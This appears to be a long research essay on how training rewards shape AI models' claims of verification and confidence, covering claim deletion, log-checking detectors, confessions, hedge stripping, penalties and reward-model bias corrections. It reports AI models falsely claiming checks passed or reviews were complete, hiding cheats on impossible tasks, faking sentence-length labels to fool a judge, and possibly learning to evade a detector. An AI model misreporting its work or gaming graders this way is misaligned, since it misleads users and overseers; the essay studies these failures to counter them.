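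The evidence that claims of success raise scores comes mainly from model judges rather than human reviewers. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's narration alone can change a model judge's verdict on whether it completed a task. Yang and colleagues cite two systems that learned to make such claims in training. A simulator inserted assurances of success, which raised its scores without making it more accurate, and an assistant called SALMON added that its own answers were helpful or perfect. They also cite a limit to the effect, since fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

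People may react similarly. Hosking and colleagues found that people overlook errors in assertive answers, and an answer that reports a test gives them a more specific reason not to check it. But a rater who knows programming may ask to see the test's output, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders used in training, which rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still concealed or denied the gaps in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. Either the correction was too narrow or other parts of training worked against it.

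### Deleting the claim

Deleting "all tests pass" from the rater's copy removes an agent's reward for claiming a check it never ran. But the rater then can't reward an agent for accurately reporting a real check, or mark it down for a lie.

Deciding what to remove is harder when a report admits to unfinished work. Suppose an editor deletes "I reviewed every file" from a dishonest report but leaves "I did not get to the last four files" in an honest one. The rater then sees a flaw only in the honest report. Deleting both statements treats the reports equally, but the model gets no reward for admitting the gap.

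The file reviews show why an overall rating won't make up for this. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that read every file missed 32% of them, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%. A rater who scored only the quality of the review would rightly rank the reviews that admitted a gap last, even though the user would have known from them that more checking was needed.

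Deletion also misses much of the problem in practice. For the agent with the 225 tests, an editor that removed "the tests pass" but kept "Done" would have deleted a true statement and left the false one.

### Showing the claim beside its record

The second treatment keeps a claim only where the rater can see the evidence for it. Yang and colleagues propose that a report include the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. In their example, an agent tested a software plugin with a simulated client and promised that it would start normally, but it hung for the user. A faithful report would have acknowledged the simulated test and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked."

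Few raters have time to read a long log, so an automated checker would have to do much of the work of comparing reports with logs. Yang and colleagues built one, called FaithDetector, by giving GPT-6 Astra the report, the earlier record of the session and guidance on common misstatements. On 2,356 claims the team had labeled, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%. The team acknowledges that the labels and the checker may share some errors.

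Catching 87% of false claims reverses the incentive to make them only if flagged claims are penalized. Suppose a claim of success earns 0.5 in extra reward and β = 0.1. If the checker only cancels the bonus for the claims it flags, and its misses are random, a false claim still earns 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 on average. At the optimum, that multiplies the odds of a false claim by e^0.65, or about 1.9. If each flagged claim instead loses 0.5, the average reward for a false claim is 0.065 − 0.435 = −0.37, and the odds shrink by a factor of about 40.

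But the checker's misses are unlikely to be random. If it always overlooks one kind of false claim, that kind keeps the full bonus, and its odds rise by a factor of 148. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

They also warn against rewarding only the absence of false claims, because an agent can then score well by reporting very little. They propose a test that compares three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the faithful one should get a high score for reporting.

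### A separate report rewarded only for honesty

The third treatment moves the model's account of what it did out of the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. This resembles scoring a stated probability separately from the answer, but a confession covers the model's conduct as well as its uncertainty.

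The reward model doesn't need advance information about whether the answer broke a rule. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an honest confession might still earn more reward than a false one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking earns more reward on average. Suppose also that a false confession would fool its judge half the time. An honest confession still earns more if the judge can confirm it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model can point to the line where it cheated.

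One of OpenAI's experiments tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. The judge often accepted these false verification claims, and over training it became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly 100% of its failures in them.

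Across tests meant to provoke bad behavior, OpenAI reports an average 4.4% chance that the model failed to comply and then did not confess. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model complied, so the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model failed. If it failed in half of all cases, it would have not confessed to about 9% of its failures, and if it failed in a tenth of them, about 44%.

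It is also unclear how much of the honesty came from the training. The tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer but gave it little reason to lie afterward, and simply asking a model to report what it did can be very effective. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on programming tasks that no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed the cheating in all 55 runs where they cheated. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus disclosed it in none of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text at all.

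Asking worked much less well in the file reviews, where the instructions requested an account of the scope. This is probably because writing code to fool one test is a specific act, while failing to open a file is easy to overlook. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, since almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Confessions are therefore least dependable for errors the model doesn't know it made.

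Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. After confession training, their model also did worse on one test that gave it a motive to answer questions wrongly on purpose. It often admitted to the wrong answers without giving the motive. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and has not yet trained models with it at large scale.

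Confessions also don't remove the incentive to make false claims. In the sentence-length experiment, the false labels stayed in the answers and kept earning reward while the confessions became more honest. A developer who wants raters to stop rewarding such claims still has to delete them from the rater's copy or check them against a record. The confession can then preserve information that deletion would lose, including which tests the agent ran, which failed and which it never tried.

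## Removing confidence wording before the rating

Raters who never see a model's claims of confidence cannot reward or punish them. A developer can hide these claims by deleting phrases from the rater's copy, by rewriting the whole copy, or by having the model state its confidence in a separate field. Users can still get the original answer in all three cases. The same methods can hide a model's claims that it verified its work, though they hide true claims along with false ones.

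### Deleting marked phrases

Deletion works from a list of phrases:

1. The policy writes an answer, and a program makes a copy of it.
2. The program searches the copy for listed phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain" or "I'm not sure, maybe".
3. It deletes each match and repairs the punctuation, so that "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" becomes "It's Nouakchott".
4. The rater scores the copy, and the developer credits the score to the original.

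Removing confidence wording with a list of search patterns takes little computation, and anyone can inspect the list, but building a good one takes work. Zhou and colleagues built theirs by reading model answers, writing search patterns and checking random samples of 100 by hand. They needed six rounds to get above 90% accuracy, and they warn that other researchers may have to adapt the patterns to other kinds of text.

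Words that express doubt in one sentence can be part of the claim in another. In "The function works unless the file is empty", the "unless" clause states when the function fails. If a rule treats that clause as a hedge and cuts it, the remaining sentence is false, and the rater scores a claim that the model never made. In the same way, "This drug could damage the liver" might become "This drug damages the liver". One test is whether the best-informed expert would keep the words. That expert would still mention the empty file but would have no reason to write "I think". Applying this test requires understanding the sentence, so a search pattern cannot do it.

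Patterns also mishandle double meanings and negation. Deleting "certain" from "It skips certain files" leaves "It skips files". Deleting "I'm certain" from "I can't say I'm certain it's Nouakchott" leaves "I can't say it's Nouakchott", which sounds like a refusal. Deleting the hedges from "probably Nouakchott, possibly Nouadhibou" leaves a list of two cities with no ranking.

Any confidence phrase missing from the removal list still raises the reward. Suppose the reference model uses one such phrase in 1% of its answers, and raters score an answer 0.5 higher when it contains the phrase. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the odds of the phrase appearing are multiplied by 148 at the optimum, which puts it in about 60% of answers.

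Deleting confidence wording also doesn't remove an assertive tone that runs through the whole answer. Hosking and colleagues found that people wrongly perceived more assertive answers as less repetitive, so tone affects judgments that have little to do with certainty.

### Rewriting the whole answer

A second language model can avoid many of these mistakes because it can edit a sentence according to its meaning. The developer gives it the answer and tells it to state every claim plainly, without emphasis, doubt or first-person remarks. A checker then compares the claims in the rewrite with those in the original and rejects any rewrite that adds, drops or changes one. If raters compare two answers, the same model rewrites both.

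Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, rewrote text in this way for a different purpose. They tested whether a detector could identify, without relying on style, if an idea in a scientific peer review came from a person, a language model or both. GPT-4o first removed hedges, emphatic adjectives, transitions and first-person expressions from the model-written sentences. It then reduced each sentence to a short statement of its core claim, without recommendations or evaluations. Detectors scored about 90% on the original text and about 60% on the rewritten text.

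The researchers say that neither step guarantees text free of stylistic cues. The rewriting may also have removed less style than the drop suggests, because the detectors were trained on ordinary sentences and the rewritten text was unfamiliar. Nobody rated the rewritten sentences for quality, and for many questions the second step would remove too much, such as the recommendation a user wants when asking whether to take two drugs together.

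Changing how confident an answer sounds can change its meaning, even when people check the result. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o vary the hedging in answers to job-interview questions and checked by hand that both versions of each answer were equivalent. One pair explains Big-O notation, which programmers use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. In the hedged version, the notation concerns "mainly" the worst case, while the confident version omits "mainly". The hedged version is more accurate because the notation applies to other cases too. In another pair, the hedged candidate calls problem-solving one of their strengths, and the confident candidate calls it their greatest.

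Seven language models gave the hedged answers an average of 2.61 out of 5 and the confident answers 3.28. Some of that gap may come from differences in the answers' content. Kharchenko and colleagues also left the text unchanged and told the models to disregard hedging. The gap shrank for some models, but the bias persisted or grew for others.

Language models also tend to change more than the task requires. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared 13 markers of style in personal narratives before and after three models rewrote them. The average effect was 1.16 standard deviations when the models were told only to rewrite the text and 1.11 when they were told to improve it, and each marker moved in the same direction under both instructions. When the models were told to keep the author's voice, the average effect was still 0.76.

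If the same happens to answers, raters will partly be scoring the editor's prose. An editor that makes clear and muddled answers read alike also removes the policy's reward for writing clearly.

### A separate field for confidence

The developer can instead tell the model to put its answer and its confidence in separate fields. A program then shows the rater only the answer, while users can see both. Because no editor changes the text, the answer keeps its meaning. At least one training method removes a stated confidence score this way before rewarding the answer.

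The model can still write "I'm certain" in the answer field, where raters may reward it. A format that allows only a name or a number prevents this, but an essay can still include such claims. A single confidence field also doesn't work well for long answers. In a biography, the model may be sure of the dates and unsure of the schools, and a user who reads "fairly sure" won't know which to check. And if nobody scores the field, training doesn't reward the model for filling it in accurately.

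### What stripping does to the incentive

Call the original answer *y* and the stripped copy *u*. If the reward depends only on *u*, the formula for the best policy becomes

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, u)/β) / Z(x)

Two wordings that strip to the same *u* have the same reward factor, which cancels when we divide their probabilities:

policy(y₁ | x) / policy(y₂ | x) = reference(y₁ | x) / reference(y₂ | x)

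Expressing certainty or doubt doesn't change the reward, so if the reference model was three times as likely to write "It's Nouakchott" as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", the trained policy is too.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) proves the result for any grouping of outputs in which every member of a group earns the same reward. Applied to stripping, its proof divides the penalty for drifting from the reference model into two parts:

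KL(policy ‖ reference) = KL for the choice of u + average KL for the choice of wording, given u

A policy that changes its wording without changing *u* increases the second part and gains no reward, so the second part is zero at the optimum.

In the earlier example, training made "I'm certain" nearly as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If the phrase were removed before rating, the model would continue to use it in 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so it would still be evidence that an answer is right.

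Stripping preserves the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones. If the reference model says "I'm certain" in 40% of its wrong answers, the trained policy will too. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, only 5% of answers to ordinary prompts contained any confidence wording. If a developer starts from a model like that and strips perfectly, the trained model will also almost never hedge.

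Calibration can also shift while the wording of each particular answer stays the same, because training changes which answers the policy gives. Suppose the reference model gets a question right 60% of the time, and hedges 10% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Raters give right answers an extra 0.2, and β = 0.1:

| | Reference model | Policy trained with stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 92% |
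| Answers with a hedge | 26% | 13% |
| Hedged answers that are right | 23% | 69% |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 73% | 95% |

The policy hedges half as often even though nobody penalized hedging, so a drop in hedging does not prove that raters dislike doubt. The remaining hedges are now too cautious, since most of the hedged answers are right. If raters instead preferred a plausible wrong answer, the policy would give it more often and its unhedged answers would become less reliable.

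The derivation also requires stripping every answer the reward model reads, both while it learns and while it scores the policy's answers. Suppose instead that the reward model learns from original answers paired with ratings of the stripped copies. The raters can no longer respond to "I'm certain". But if strengtheners appear more often in right answers, as they did for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, and raters can partly recognize right answers, then answers with strengtheners will get higher ratings on average. The reward model may learn this correlation and reward the phrase itself, even in wrong answers.

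Direct preference optimization cannot easily meet this condition, because it trains the policy on the rated texts themselves. Training on the originals lets in the correlation between confidence wording and ratings, while training on the stripped copies doesn't determine how often the policy should use the removed wording.

Real training can also end before it reaches the optimum. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* reports training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with several values of β. The model's behavior changed by about the predicted amount when β was at least 1.5, but not at smaller values. The paper attributes the mismatch to too few training steps and samples. The experiments measured which option the model picked from a short list, so they don't show whether its wording stayed the same. A neural network uses the same weights for content and wording, so training that improves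 one could disturb the other.

### Removing only strengtheners, or hedges too

A developer who worries mainly about overconfidence might delete strengtheners and leave hedges alone. Suppose the reference model uses a strengthener in 10% of its answers and a hedge in another 10%. Raters add 0.2 for a strengthener and subtract 0.2 for a hedge, and β = 0.1. The trained policy then depends on what the developer deletes:

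| Deleted from the rater's copy | Strengthener | Plain statement | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.6% | 51.5% | 0.9% |
| Strengtheners only | 10.9% | 87.6% | 1.5% |
| Strengtheners and hedges | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Removing confident wording but leaving hedges in ends the bonus for certainty but not the penalty for doubt. The penalty seems to be larger than the bonus, so nearly all the hedges still disappear from the model's answers.

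Two-sided stripping removes both effects without the developer needing to know their size or direction, which is useful because judges differ. The model judges in Kharchenko and colleagues' interviews preferred confident answers, but *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in VLFeedback, a dataset of answers about images rated by GPT-4V, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones among pairs of similar length. Some of those hedges may have deserved the preference, since an honest description of an unclear image needs them. But a developer who assumed that every judge dislikes hedging and added a bonus for it would have made the imbalance worse.

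The price of two-sided stripping is that the rater loses the model's warnings.

### An illustration with 100 answers

The following example shows how large that drawback could be. It assumes raters accept answers at the reliance rates from the trivia game, about 90% for unhedged openings and 10% for hedged ones. The other numbers are invented. Of 100 answers, 60 have no hedge, and 90% of those are right. The remaining 40 have a hedge, and 40% of those are right.

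When raters see the hedges, they accept 90% of the 6 unhedged wrong answers and 10% of the 24 hedged wrong ones, or 7.8 in total. When every answer looks like a plain statement, they accept 90% of all 30 wrong answers, or 27.

| | Hedges visible | All shown as plain statements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 7.8 | 27 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 50.2 | 63 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72.4 | 66 |

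Removing confidence wording leads raters to accept some right answers they would have rejected for their hedges, but also even more wrong ones. Raters accepted 72% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones when they could see the hedges, but 90% of both when the hedges were removed, which makes the ratings useless for teaching accuracy.

Whether removing hedges reduces raters' mistakes overall depends on how often hedged answers are right. If more than half are right, a rater who rejects 90% of them makes more mistakes than one who accepts 90%. Removing the hedges then leads to more correct decisions, although raters still accept more wrong answers. Well under half of the hedged answers were right for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, but a more accurate model may hedge many answers that turn out to be right.

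These raters also can judge answers only by their wording, and the illustration counts looking an answer up as rejecting it. A rater who can check every fact loses little without the hedges. Two-sided stripping is therefore safest when raters have an answer key or plenty of time for research, but such raters probably need it least, because they don't have to judge accuracy from the wording.

### Confidence that people read into AI answers

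People still form an impression of a model's confidence after its confidence wording is removed. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) asked people to watch another person or an artificial agent make choices and to rate how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants saw only the choices and how fast they were made, with no text.

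In one of the seven experiments, 56 people watched two agents choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The program generated both agents' behavior in the same way and changed only the label. People gave the "computer algorithm" an average confidence of 57 and the "other person" 48. The gap was only four points when the agents chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and there was no overall gap when they judged emotions in photographs of faces.

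Beliefs about ability explain at least part of this. In the last experiment, people first watched one algorithm choose correctly 79% of the time and another do so 54% of the time. The two algorithms then performed equally well, but people still rated the first as more confident (59 versus 55).

Raters who expect AI to be accurate may likewise read an answer as confident even after its confidence wording is removed. This should matter little when they compare two AI answers, because the same expectation applies to both. It matters more when they score one answer at a time or decide whether to check a fact. The effect may weaken with experience, since it was strongest at the start of the first experiment, before people had watched many choices.

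### Tests on edited answers

There appears to be no published experiment that removes confidence wording from answers and compares people's ratings of the edited and original versions. The closest experiment, by Hosking and colleagues, used style instructions that also changed the content. Other researchers have removed something else from answers before people judged them, or have neutralized style for non-human judges.

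Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, removed false statements. They showed 148 IBM employees biographies written by ChatGPT in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Some read the original, some read a version with "[..]" in place of the false parts, and some read a version that made the false parts vague, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Two more groups read the full text with either the false or the true parts highlighted.

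On a five-point scale, people rated the originals 3.15 for correctness, the cut versions 3.77 and the vague versions 3.78. They also rated the system as more trustworthy, at 3.87 for both edited versions against 3.22 for the originals. Ratings of completeness and coherence did not differ significantly, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in either.

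The edited biographies deserved their higher ratings for correctness, because they contained fewer errors. But using this editing to prepare answers for training would backfire. If the editor removes a false claim, an answer that makes the claim and one that omits it can end up as the same text and earn the same reward, so training does not discourage the policy from making it. A neutral rewriter that fixes mistakes would have the same effect. Do and Geyer also used human labels to identify false statements and corrected the vague versions by hand, which a developer could not do for every answer in training.

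Rewriting all answers in the same style is closer to removing confidence wording. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge their own answers against another model's. They measured each judge's bias as the share of comparisons in which it picked its own answer, minus the share in which a panel of other models picked the judge's answer. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. This reduced the bias by more than half, from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for a small Llama model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for a large one. The judges may still have recognized their own content or traces of their own style.

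Removing the influence of style can also show how little else human judgments reflect. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined human preferences between AI-written descriptions of emotions in videos. A simple formula using only each description's length and which model wrote it predicted people's choices about as well as fine-tuned models given the descriptions or videos. The researchers then trained a reward model whose content score could not track length or the usual win rate of the model that wrote the description. Its accuracy score was 50.5, close to chance, compared with 61.3 for a similar model without this restriction.

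They caution that the restriction may have removed real signs of quality that coincided with style, and that their result does not show that people choose by style alone. Still, the result suggests a risk in removing confidence wording. If raters were relying on style instead of checking the answers, removing it will not make them check, and their ratings may become noisier.

Researchers could test the effect of removing confidence wording by randomly assigning raters to see the original answers, copies without strengtheners, or copies without strengtheners and hedges. A separate group would check that the edits preserved the meaning. The main question would be whether ratings of the edited copies follow accuracy more closely than ratings of the originals. Ratings alone don't show what a model learns, so the researchers would also have to train a model on each set of ratings and count the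 strengtheners and hedges in its right and wrong answers.

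## Penalizing confident wording

A penalty subtracts points for confident phrases instead of hiding them, so raters still see the hedges that stripping would remove. But the developer has to decide how much to subtract and whether to penalize correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### A flat penalty

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every answer that contains a strengthener. If raters add b for sounding certain and the developer subtracts f, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp((b − f)/β) at the optimum. The factor is the same for right and wrong answers.

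Take again the model that says "I'm certain" in 20% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, with a rating bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1:

| Flat penalty | Right answers with "I'm certain" | Wrong answers with "I'm certain" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 0.7% |

A penalty restores the reference model's habits only if it equals the bonus. An error of 0.2 in either direction greatly changes them, and with β = 0.02 an error of 0.04 would do the same. Developers rarely know the bonus that precisely, and it probably differs between groups of raters. Strengtheners earned no bonus in the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, so any flat penalty based on those ratings would be too large.

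A penalty that is too large also punishes justified confidence. A model that is right 99% of the time when it says "I'm certain" loses as many points for the phrase as a model that is guessing. With the penalty of 0.7, the phrase is still more common in right answers than in wrong ones, but 97% of right answers lack it, so it seldom helps users.

### A fine for confident mistakes

The developer can instead subtract f only when an answer with a strengthener turns out to be wrong. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. Adding the strengthener then changes its expected reward by

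b − (1 − p) × f

This is positive when p is greater than 1 − b/f. With b = 1 and f = 5, saying "I'm certain" raises the average reward if the model has more than an 80% chance of being right. At 90%, the phrase adds 0.5 on average, and at 70% it subtracts 0.5. With β = 0.1, those differences multiply or divide the odds of the phrase by 148, so "I'm certain" comes to mean something close to "more than 80% likely". This assumes that the model can distinguish its 90% answers from its 70% answers.

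The threshold depends on the ratio of b to f, so a developer who misjudges the raters' bonus also gets the threshold wrong. If b is really 2, the threshold is 60%, and if b is 0.5, it is 90%. If raters give no bonus, expressing certainty never raises the model's expected reward, however high its confidence. The developer would then have to add a reward for certainty to keep the model using the phrase.

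The developer also has to know which answers are wrong. In mathematics or programming, an answer key or a test can often settle that. For most other questions the fine depends on raters noticing the error. If they catch a share d of errors, the expected fine shrinks to (1 − p) × d × f, and the threshold falls to 1 − b/(d × f):

| Share of errors caught | Average fine for a confident error | Certainty pays above |
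|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 80% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 60% |
| 25% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 20% | 1 | 0%, so always |

If raters catch only a fifth of errors, the average penalty for a confident mistake equals the bonus for confident wording. Confident wording then raises a model's expected score whenever its answer has any chance of being right.

A fifth is not a pessimistic figure, since crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues reported factual errors in assertive answers at about a tenth of the true rate. Assertive wording therefore weakens the penalty meant to deter it, and training on human feedback may make errors even harder to catch.

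In principle, a larger fine can compensate for the errors raters miss. If raters catch a tenth of errors, a fine of 50 restores the 80% threshold. But raters also mark some right answers as wrong. If they do this to 2% of right answers, the average fine on a right answer is 0.02 × 50 = 1, which cancels the whole bonus, so expressing certainty never raises the expected score, however much the model knows. A large fine therefore works only if raters almost never reject a right answer.

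A model can also avoid the penalty without expressing doubt. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it can drop "I'm certain" and write "It's Nouakchott", which readers seem to rely on just as much. To prevent this, the developer has to penalize every wrong answer that lacks a hedge. The same formula applies, with b now being the points raters take off for hedging.

### An ideal order of rewards

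A fine on unhedged errors implies a ranking of four kinds of answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose the same ranking as a standard for reward models that are capable of judging the task. Writing C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for an expression of uncertainty, the rewards should satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, but a hedged wrong answer should never score higher than a right one.

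When a model will hedge depends on the sizes of the gaps between the rewards as well as their order. Suppose the four rewards are 11, 10, 4 and 0. Hedging lowers the reward by 1 point when the answer is right and raises it by 4 when the answer is wrong, so the model should hedge when its chance of being right is below 80%, just as with b = 1 and f = 5. If the rewards are 11, 7, 1 and 0, the order is the same, but hedging lowers the reward by 4 when the answer is right and raises it by only 1 when the answer is wrong. The model should then hedge only when its chance of being right is below 20%.

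Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models follow this order. Three came from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and all four scored close to the best available models on a standard leaderboard. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The questions covered common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. Each answer was worded both directly, as "The answer is ...", and with uncertainty, as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...".

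All five reward models significantly favored direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, which reverses the bottom of the order. They often got the middle of the order wrong too. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained the hedge.

These results are stronger than those the preference datasets can give, because the content was identical and the researchers knew which answers were right. However, they come from reward models rather than people, and from only one wording of doubt. They also don't show whether the reward models learned the bias from raters or exaggerated a slight preference, as the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested seems to have done.

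### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the bias inside the reward model, without changing the answers or subtracting points by rule. Before a reward model produces its score, it turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. A last layer, the reward head, converts these into the reward. The correction removes the part of the activations that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones:

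1. Feed the reward model many answers in both versions, and record the activations h at the end of each answer.
2. Average the activations of the hedged answers, subtract the average for the direct answers, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging.
3. For any new answer, replace h with h − α(p·h)p, where p·h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction and α sets how much of it to remove.
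4. Let the reward head score the new activations.

If the reward head is linear, step 3 multiplies the average effect of the hedge on the reward by 1 − α. Suppose a hedge normally lowers the reward by 2 points. With α = 0.5 it lowers the reward by 1 point, and with α = 1 it has no effect. Any α above 1 reverses the bias, so with α = 1.5 the hedge raises the reward by 1 point.

With α = 1, the penalty for hedging shrank in all five reward models. They scored hedged wrong answers higher than before and more often chose the correct answer when it contained a hedge. The correction also left a useful difference between easy and hard questions. A reward model still preferred direct answers when it had ranked them correctly before the correction, and it preferred hedged answers when it had ranked the direct ones wrongly. This makes sense if the removed direction carried only the average effect of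 hedging, and not the part that varied with the reward model's certainty.

The correction did not change average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, which was 70.1% both before and after. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty was expressed in answers from that test on which the original and corrected reward models disagreed. The answers that the corrected models preferred expressed significantly more uncertainty. This confirms that the direction represents hedging outside the template, but not that the extra hedging was deserved.

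### Too much correction

A second experiment by Fein and colleagues shows that the correction can easily go too far. They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" highest on questions it gets right and "low" highest on those it gets wrong. They measured calibration with a rank correlation, which is 0 when the top-scoring label is unrelated to correctness and 1 when the two rise together perfectly.

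They then found a direction for each confidence label and removed these directions at three strengths:

| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

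For the larger Qwen model, complete removal (α = 1) doubled the correlation to 0.39, the highest in the experiment, but increasing α to 1.5 eliminated nearly all of the correlation. The two Llama models lost more than half of their correlation at α = 1, the setting that worked best for both Qwen models.

Fein and colleagues attribute the difference to what the directions encode. In a strongly biased reward model, the directions mostly encode an undeserved preference for high confidence. In a better-calibrated one, they also encode the model's estimate of whether the answer is right, so removing them removes that estimate along with the bias. This made the best-calibrated reward models the easiest to harm.

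A developer can't know in advance how strong the penalty should be. They would have to test different strengths on questions with known answers, and repeat the test for each new reward model. The best strength may also differ between subjects, and one chosen using questions with known answers may not work well on open-ended ones, which the experiment did not cover.

Overcorrection has already happened with length. Older reward models favored long answers, so developers selected training data to remove the preference. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and used a language model to lengthen them to an average of 477. The old DeBERTa model favored the longer versions. Several newer reward models favored the shorter ones, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had presumably aimed for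 neutrality, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the overcorrection.

### Judges that penalize hedges and judges that reward them

A correction for confident wording can also shift ratings in the wrong direction. Many developers use language models as judges in place of human raters, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether these judges dislike hedging.

In 2024 they mostly did. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds strengtheners and hedges to existing answers without changing whether they are correct. In one part, a judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. These are the shares of correct answers by GPT-4 that three of the five judges accepted:

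| Judge | Plain statement | Strengthener | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Plain statements did best with most of the judges and hedged statements did worst, as in the preference datasets. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception on this task. When the judges had to choose which of two answers was correct, all five did worse if only the correct answer was hedged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%.

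Such a bias can reverse a comparison between models. A larger Llama judge preferred the answers of a stronger GPT model to those of a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

The wording hardly affected human judges in the same study. Three groups of three people graded the same 100 answers, which were worded plainly for one group, with strengtheners for another and with hedges for the third. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, and the last difference amounts to about one judgment in 300. The judges had reference answers, so they didn't need to rely on the wording to judge correctness. Raters without reference answers may still dislike hedges, but the result suggests that having them protects people from a bias that still affects model judges.

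By November 2026, a study of answers about images had found the opposite bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* took 96 answers from a small model and changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be". It also added openings like "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but the average scores from three judges rose:

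| Judge | Original answers | With hedges and added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

All three increases were statistically significant. The judges also flagged fewer of the altered answers as describing things that were not in the image, but only by one to three answers out of 96.

Because the edit combined hedges with the openings, it can't show how much of the gain came from hedging. An opening that mentions the image may make an answer sound better supported, which is closer to claiming verification than to expressing doubt. Still, after direct preference optimization on the VLFeedback dataset, whose labels favored hedged answers, the small model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before and used "seems to be" about four times as often.

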